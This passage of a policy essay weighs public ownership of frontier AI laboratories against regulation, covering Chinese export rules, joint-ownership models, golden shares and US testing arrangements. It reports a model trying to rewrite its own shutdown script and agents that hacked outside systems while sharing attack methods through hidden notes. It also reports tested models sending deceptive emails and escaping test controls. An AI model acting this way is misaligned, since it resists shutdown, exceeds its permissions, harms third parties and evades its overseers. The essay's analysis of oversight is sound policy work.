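The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in weapons work. American officials disagree, and one told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The Cairo Review says Beijing would consider harsher measures if the United States crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on companies with other priorities, but that tighter licenses and compulsory access would probably come first.

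Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing open-weight models whenever it wanted, so it must have judged the risks acceptable so far. Open models win users and goodwill abroad and undercut expensive American ones. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop the releases, since the authorities already watch Chinese networks closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

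On October 16 China moved to tighten its rules by proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls could restrict exports of models with at least two trillion weights or with certain world-leading abilities, and would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data (Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026)). Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion weights, is above the size threshold. But the draft excludes technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models over the internet.

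Within a week of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. So Beijing still allows open weights, but it has created a registration process that it could use to block releases.

Under a policy DeepSeek published on December 3, approval to offer a model online no longer covers publishing its weights, which needs a separate decision (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026)). The difference matters because someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the provider's filters. In a test by the safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with those filters on and in 40% with them off.

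It is hard to tell how far China's proposed limits on foreign access to its AI models are a reaction to Washington. Chinese officials were discussing them with the leading companies within weeks of the June order, but China had already taken steps to keep its AI in the country (AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026)). The order probably made such limits easier to defend. A full American takeover would set a much bigger precedent, and if Beijing responded by ending open releases, the effect on safety would be mixed. Fewer powerful models would be available for misuse, but outside researchers could no longer examine China's best ones.

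### Are talks easier between owners?

A president who controls the laboratory can promise to stop a training run and then stop it. A president may need a new law to stop a private company's run, and the company might challenge that law in court. State ownership could therefore make such a promise quicker to carry out and perhaps easier for other countries to believe.

Governments can negotiate over AI without owning the weights. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, while private companies held nearly all the frontier weights in both countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, inspects privately owned reactors in Japan as well as state-owned ones elsewhere. Inspectors need a legal right to enter, which a parliament can grant whether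 the site is publicly or privately owned.

Public ownership could make inspection harder. A government might let foreign inspectors into a company's data center but not into a secret state laboratory that also worked for the military.

### Joint ownership by several states

Several countries could own a frontier AI project jointly if ownership by one country would frighten the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for joint ownership, assuming that the first AGI project might become powerful enough to govern the world in practice. It prefers a government project to a private one because democracies have at least some experience of controlling political power. It also prefers a joint project to a national one, because the other members could object if one government turned authoritarian. Forethought holds these views weakly and says they leave out many other considerations.

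Its precedent for a temporary agreement is Intelsat, an international body that countries created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States took part through a private company, Comsat, which began with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions also needed support from members with another 12.5%. The first agreement was explicitly interim, and the permanent one that replaced it in 1973 capped any member at 40% of the votes.

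| | Atomic Development Authority, 1946 | Intelsat, from 1964 | Forethought's AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All countries, through the UN | Open to nearly all countries | Democracies |
| Votes | No veto over punishment | In proportion to investment | Fixed, with larger shares for some countries |
| Duration | Permanent | Interim, then renegotiated | Interim, then renegotiated |
| Countries outside | None, if it worked | Soviet Union founded a rival body | Share of the benefits and promises of safety |

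Forethought would fix each country's votes so that no country could gain power by increasing its population, which AGI might make possible very quickly, for example through digital people. It rejects one vote per country because about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It would admit only democracies, partly because the United States would never accept a global vote. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

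Suppose the United States had 50% of the votes, five allies had 10% each, and any change to a model needed two-thirds. The United States could block any change alone, but would need the votes of two allies to pass one. A president who wanted to retrain the model before an election would have to persuade two foreign governments to agree. That would be a better safeguard than a board whose members the president can dismiss.

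The safeguard works only if the members also share custody of the weights, and Forethought's note leaves open whether they would. If all the weights sat in Nevada, an American president could send soldiers to the building and ignore the vote. Giving every member a copy would prevent that but make theft easier. If each site had a 5% yearly chance of losing its copy, six sites would have a 26% chance of losing at least one. The members could also encrypt the weights and divide the key, so that nobody could unlock them without, say, four of the six governments. That protects stored copies fairly well, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the host country could still seize a running system. Spreading the data centers among the members, as the 1946 advisers proposed for the plants, might help. If no country had enough chips to train the next model alone, it would gain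 much less by seizing its local data center.

Getting the United States to join would be hard. It gained from every new member of Intelsat because a satellite network is worth more when other countries build ground stations, but a frontier model works without foreign partners. The June order also treated British and German citizens as security risks, which is a poor basis for sharing custody with their governments. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

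China would be outside the project, much as the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded Intersputnik in 1971. A second AGI project would keep the race going, whereas a second satellite network did no great harm. Forethought warns that countries facing a possible world government might steal the weights, cut safety work or attack the project, so it proposes offering them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Baruch failed to make such promises credible, and doing so would be hard here too, because outsiders would have to trust a group that would soon be too powerful to resist.

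America's allies have bargaining power. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Netherlands, materials from Japan, memory from South Korea and factories in Taiwan, and the United States would need many years to replace them all.

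## Can rules deliver the same safety without ownership?

Sharing ownership with allies would take years to negotiate, and a takeover by one country could alarm the others. Regulation avoids both problems, but it can replace ownership only if it makes the models as safe. Most of the benefits people expect from public ownership depend on specific powers, such as stopping a training run or inspecting a server. A legislature can give officials many of those powers without public ownership.

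### Matching each benefit to a rule

| Benefit expected from ownership | Rule that could supply it | What an owner might still do better |
|---|---|---|
| Money for safety work | A levy on developers that pays for outside research | Direct the company's own researchers |
| A halt to dangerous training | Licenses for large training runs, with an emergency stop | Stop a run that worries the staff but breaks no rule |
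| Secure storage | Mandatory standards, plus vetting and counterintelligence from the government | Give up sales to keep a model offline |
| Inspection | Resident inspectors who may see any record | Replace managers who hide problems |
| Limits on release | A license with published grounds for refusal | Very little |

Funding for safety work is probably the easiest benefit of public ownership to replace. A levy would be harder to avoid than a rule requiring companies to devote a fixed share of their computing to safety, because a company could count ordinary product work toward that quota. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A 0.1% levy on the $420 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 would have raised $420 million.

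A halt to training may work better as a rule than through ownership, because a rule can apply to every American developer at once. A state that owned one company and stopped its training would mostly help that company's rivals. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Other regulators already have emergency powers to order halts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) owns no airline, but after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes it grounded every 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months, starting in March 2019.

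Inspection could again follow the example of nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each American plant. Resident inspectors at an AI company could read test results, sit in on release decisions and talk to employees in private. They would also see models that the company uses internally, which a review just before release can miss.

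Liability is a weaker substitute, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* suggests using punitive damages, which exceed the actual harm, to address catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. One way to do this is to charge a company, after a small accident, for the much larger disaster it risked.

The company in the earlier example is worth $500 billion and saves $1 billion by skipping tests, at a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $5 trillion disaster. Suppose skipping the tests also adds a one-in-ten chance of a minor accident. If courts charge $50 billion for that accident, the company expects to pay $5 billion for skipping the tests. This equals the expected harm from the disaster and is more than the $1 billion it saves, so it runs the tests. But to set that charge, courts would have to estimate the odds of something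 that has never happened, which would be very hard. The method also fails if no minor accident happens before the disaster, for example because a model behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm.

### The golden share

In June 2025 the US government obtained a golden share in US Steel without investing any money. The share lets the president block the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad, cutting promised investment or, for some years, closing certain plants. The president also chooses one director. That September, the commerce secretary's warning of a veto was enough to keep US Steel processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois.

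A golden share in an AI company could let its holder stop the company from releasing a model, starting a very large training run, moving weights abroad or dismissing the head of safety. But it can't make the company run a test, and it has no effect on choices that managers never bring to the holder, such as ignoring an alarm.

A licensing law would usually be better than a golden share. A regulator normally has to explain a refusal and defend it in court, whereas a shareholder can vote no without giving a reason. That makes a golden share faster to use, but also easier for a president to use to seek favors. A law would also bind every developer, including new ones, while the government has to negotiate each golden share separately. The US government had unusual leverage over US Steel because the president can block foreign takeovers on national security grounds. European law could be a further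 obstacle for some countries, since the European Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that Britain's golden share in the airport company BAA broke rules on the free movement of capital.

### What the US government already controls

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal government's main office for testing frontier models. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first.

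President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2. It encourages developers to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release, and to give some critical infrastructure operators limited access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day period. Trump had refused to sign a version in May, telling reporters that nothing should get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune (2026)).

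The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). That test makes sense for catching models that could help hackers, but it might miss a model that was good at deceiving its overseers and mediocre at hacking.

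The administration presented its framework for these reviews to the leading companies in early August but has not published it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan (2026) nevertheless describes some of them in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Officials from several agencies conduct the voluntary review, which lasts up to 30 days. It covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said the framework does not clearly define either term. Open-weight models appear to be exempt.

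During a review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail and restricts access even for the company's own employees. If companies comply, the government would have more control over who can access a model during those 30 days than it would get from owning half the shares under the Sanders bill. The review would also cover unreleased models, which most proposals leave out even though the agents that hacked Hugging Face were partly running on one.

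On September 29 Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promise "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and keep it from hacking other systems. They also promise to have an "independent external auditor" assess those controls, and to set up a board committee that reviews reports from internal and external auditors. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

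Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The outside audits are probably the most useful part, but their value depends on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees this as a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is still a good one. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even a fully independent auditor may struggle.

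Trump said at the signing that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All of them serve at the president's pleasure, so the task force adds no check on him.

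### Licensing without a law

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that all this amounts to a licensing system Congress never authorized. The June order disclaims any power to require a license, but ten days later the government used export controls against Anthropic. OpenAI then waited for the administration's go-ahead, which came in July, before launching GPT-5.6 widely. On this view, a company that has watched the government punish a competitor can't treat a request as voluntary.

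The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits. If the rules are unpublished, an administration could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

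Critics on the right have made the same complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Nolan, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework, though they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret.

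The administration defends its approach as working with companies instead of regulating them, which the vice president praised on the day of the accord (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump has argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's legislative proposals obsolete.

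The best argument for the administration's approach is speed. Officials produced a review framework in about two months, while Congress was deadlocked. But the government could move quickly and still publish who decides, on what grounds and by when, keeping only the test questions classified. Congress could also write the powers and procedures into law and let an agency update the technical thresholds.

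The charge that this is licensing is about half right. The government has shown that it can delay a release, but Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* points out that the order doesn't let it require safety tests or stop a launch. To do more, it has to use export law, which concerns who receives a model and has little to do with how the developer tested it. Companies therefore face much of the arbitrariness of licensing but few of the safety requirements that would protect the public. Public ownership would fix the lack of safety requirements but make the arbitrariness worse, because a president who controlled the owner would not need export law or any other pretext to delay a release.

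### Bills, blueprints and private regulators

| Proposal | Testing before release | Security of weights | Power to stop a release | Stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and framework | Voluntary, up to 30 days | High-security storage during review | None in the order itself | In use, but unpublished |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Mandatory | No standard for guarding the government's copies | Yes, if a developer does not comply | Not law |
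| OpenAI's blueprint | Mandatory for the most capable models | Required for unreleased weights | None | A company's proposal |
| Ball's private governance | Set by a private certifier | Set by a private certifier | None, but the developer can lose legal protection | A proposal |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes more extensive rules than one might expect from a company that would have to follow them. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Large developers would also have to pay for a yearly outside audit, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and guard unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. CAISI would certify independent assessors, who would periodically examine developers' security and the models they use internally. That would partly answer Desai's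 question about the auditors.

But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. If companies submit 12 models a year, each evaluation takes eight weeks, and CAISI has enough staff for only one at a time, it can finish about six. The other six go on sale without a completed government evaluation. A deadline is still reasonable, because without one a slow or hostile agency could block a model forever by doing nothing. A fairer rule might let the agency extend the deadline once if it gave a judge its reasons.

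OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, including California's SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small fine for a company that could save $1 billion by skipping tests, but the law is in force. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing it will affect AI governance well beyond the state. If Congress overrode the state laws and left CAISI weak, developers could have less oversight than they do now.

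In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, says oversight belongs where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". This would be a considerable change, because the NSA now decides which models to review. One drawback of civilian control is that the intelligence agencies know the most about foreign hackers, but a civilian agency can ask for their help. Congress had passed neither this bill nor the draft Great American AI Act by December 2026. That month, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing before release "at the true frontier".

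Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a system with less direct government involvement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers who chose to join. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The government would oversee the private bodies and could revoke the license of any that did its job badly.

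Private certifiers could pay much higher salaries than a federal agency and rewrite their standards within weeks, but they would depend on the companies they judge. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments and could go elsewhere if they expected a poor rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. Under Ball's proposal, the government can shut out a lax certifier, but it needs officials who can recognize one. The proposal also trades away some liability, which seems unwise for risks where the threat of a lawsuit still makes companies more careful.

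### What an owner might know or decide that a regulator could not

No rule can list every choice that affects safety, so an owner who appoints good managers could still have an advantage. Regulators can partly match it by making managers personally responsible. Under rules in force since 2016, British regulators must approve a bank's senior managers and can fine them personally. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A similar rule for AI could require regulators to approve each developer's chief executive and head of safety, and hold both responsible for unreasonable risks, even ones that no specific rule forbids.

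This power would still be weaker than ownership. A regulator can reject an unsuitable candidate, but it can't pick the most careful one or tell the laboratory to spend a year on a promising but unprofitable safety idea. If the best way to make AI safe turns out to be research that no company wants to do on its own models, an owner could order it, while a regulator would have to fund it elsewhere and demand access to the models.

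The other possible advantage of ownership is access to facts that outsiders can't see. In late September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In August, OpenAI researchers had traced the Hugging Face incident back to early May, when agents struggling with their assigned tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial methods of attack. A regulator who saw only the finished model would have had little chance of finding these notes.

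An on-site inspector might have found it, but would have needed to know where to look. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion, although the bank's main regulator had dozens of examiners on site. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information out of its reports to them. The traders had also been hiding losses from their own managers, so the people in charge didn't know the truth either. A minister in charge of a state-owned AI laboratory would likewise depend on what its managers chose to report. Whistleblower protection and the right to search internal records would help an owner and a regulator about equally.

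### Is the regulator strong enough?

The strongest objection to all these proposals is that they assume a capable regulator, and regulators can fail. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the plane's flight-control software. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. Grounding the planes afterwards worked well, but an AI regulator that acted only after a disaster would be much less useful.

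CAISI is in a weaker position than the FAA was. It tests models under voluntary agreements and has no power to demand a model, enter a company or block a release. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. That would pay for only five researchers at $2 million a year each, which a public laboratory might have to offer to compete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had more than ninety times as much that year. OpenAI says CAISI still needs a permanent legal basis, faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers, among other things. Recruiting is likely to be slow, since Tech Force, a federal program to bring technical staff into government, had taken on only ten people by early June 2026.

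A regulator with enough staff can learn a great deal about models it doesn't own. Britain gave the body that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023. In tests in July 2026, the institute counted 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organizations, including deceptive emails and fake accounts on a software site. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. The institute found this behavior without owning either model, but its own controls failed to keep the models within the test.

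A government that nationalized an AI company would still need the independent experts that CAISI lacks now. The company's experts would come with it, but they would be the people whose work needed checking. Without other experts, the government would depend on them much as the Post Office depended on the telephone companies' executives.

The case for public ownership is stronger if an emergency comes before Congress has built a regulator, because a government that believed a company was about to lose control of a model might not have two years to recruit inspectors. Even then, the government would need the power to stop the company's computers that day, and an emergency law could provide that power much faster than a purchase or a court fight over compensation.

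The regulator would cost little by comparison. A hundred resident inspectors at $1 million each, including support staff and computing, would cost $100 million a year. Fees on developers could cover that, as fees on nuclear plants cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. The inspectors would also need a legal right to enter the companies and see unreleased models, which Congress has not given CAISI.
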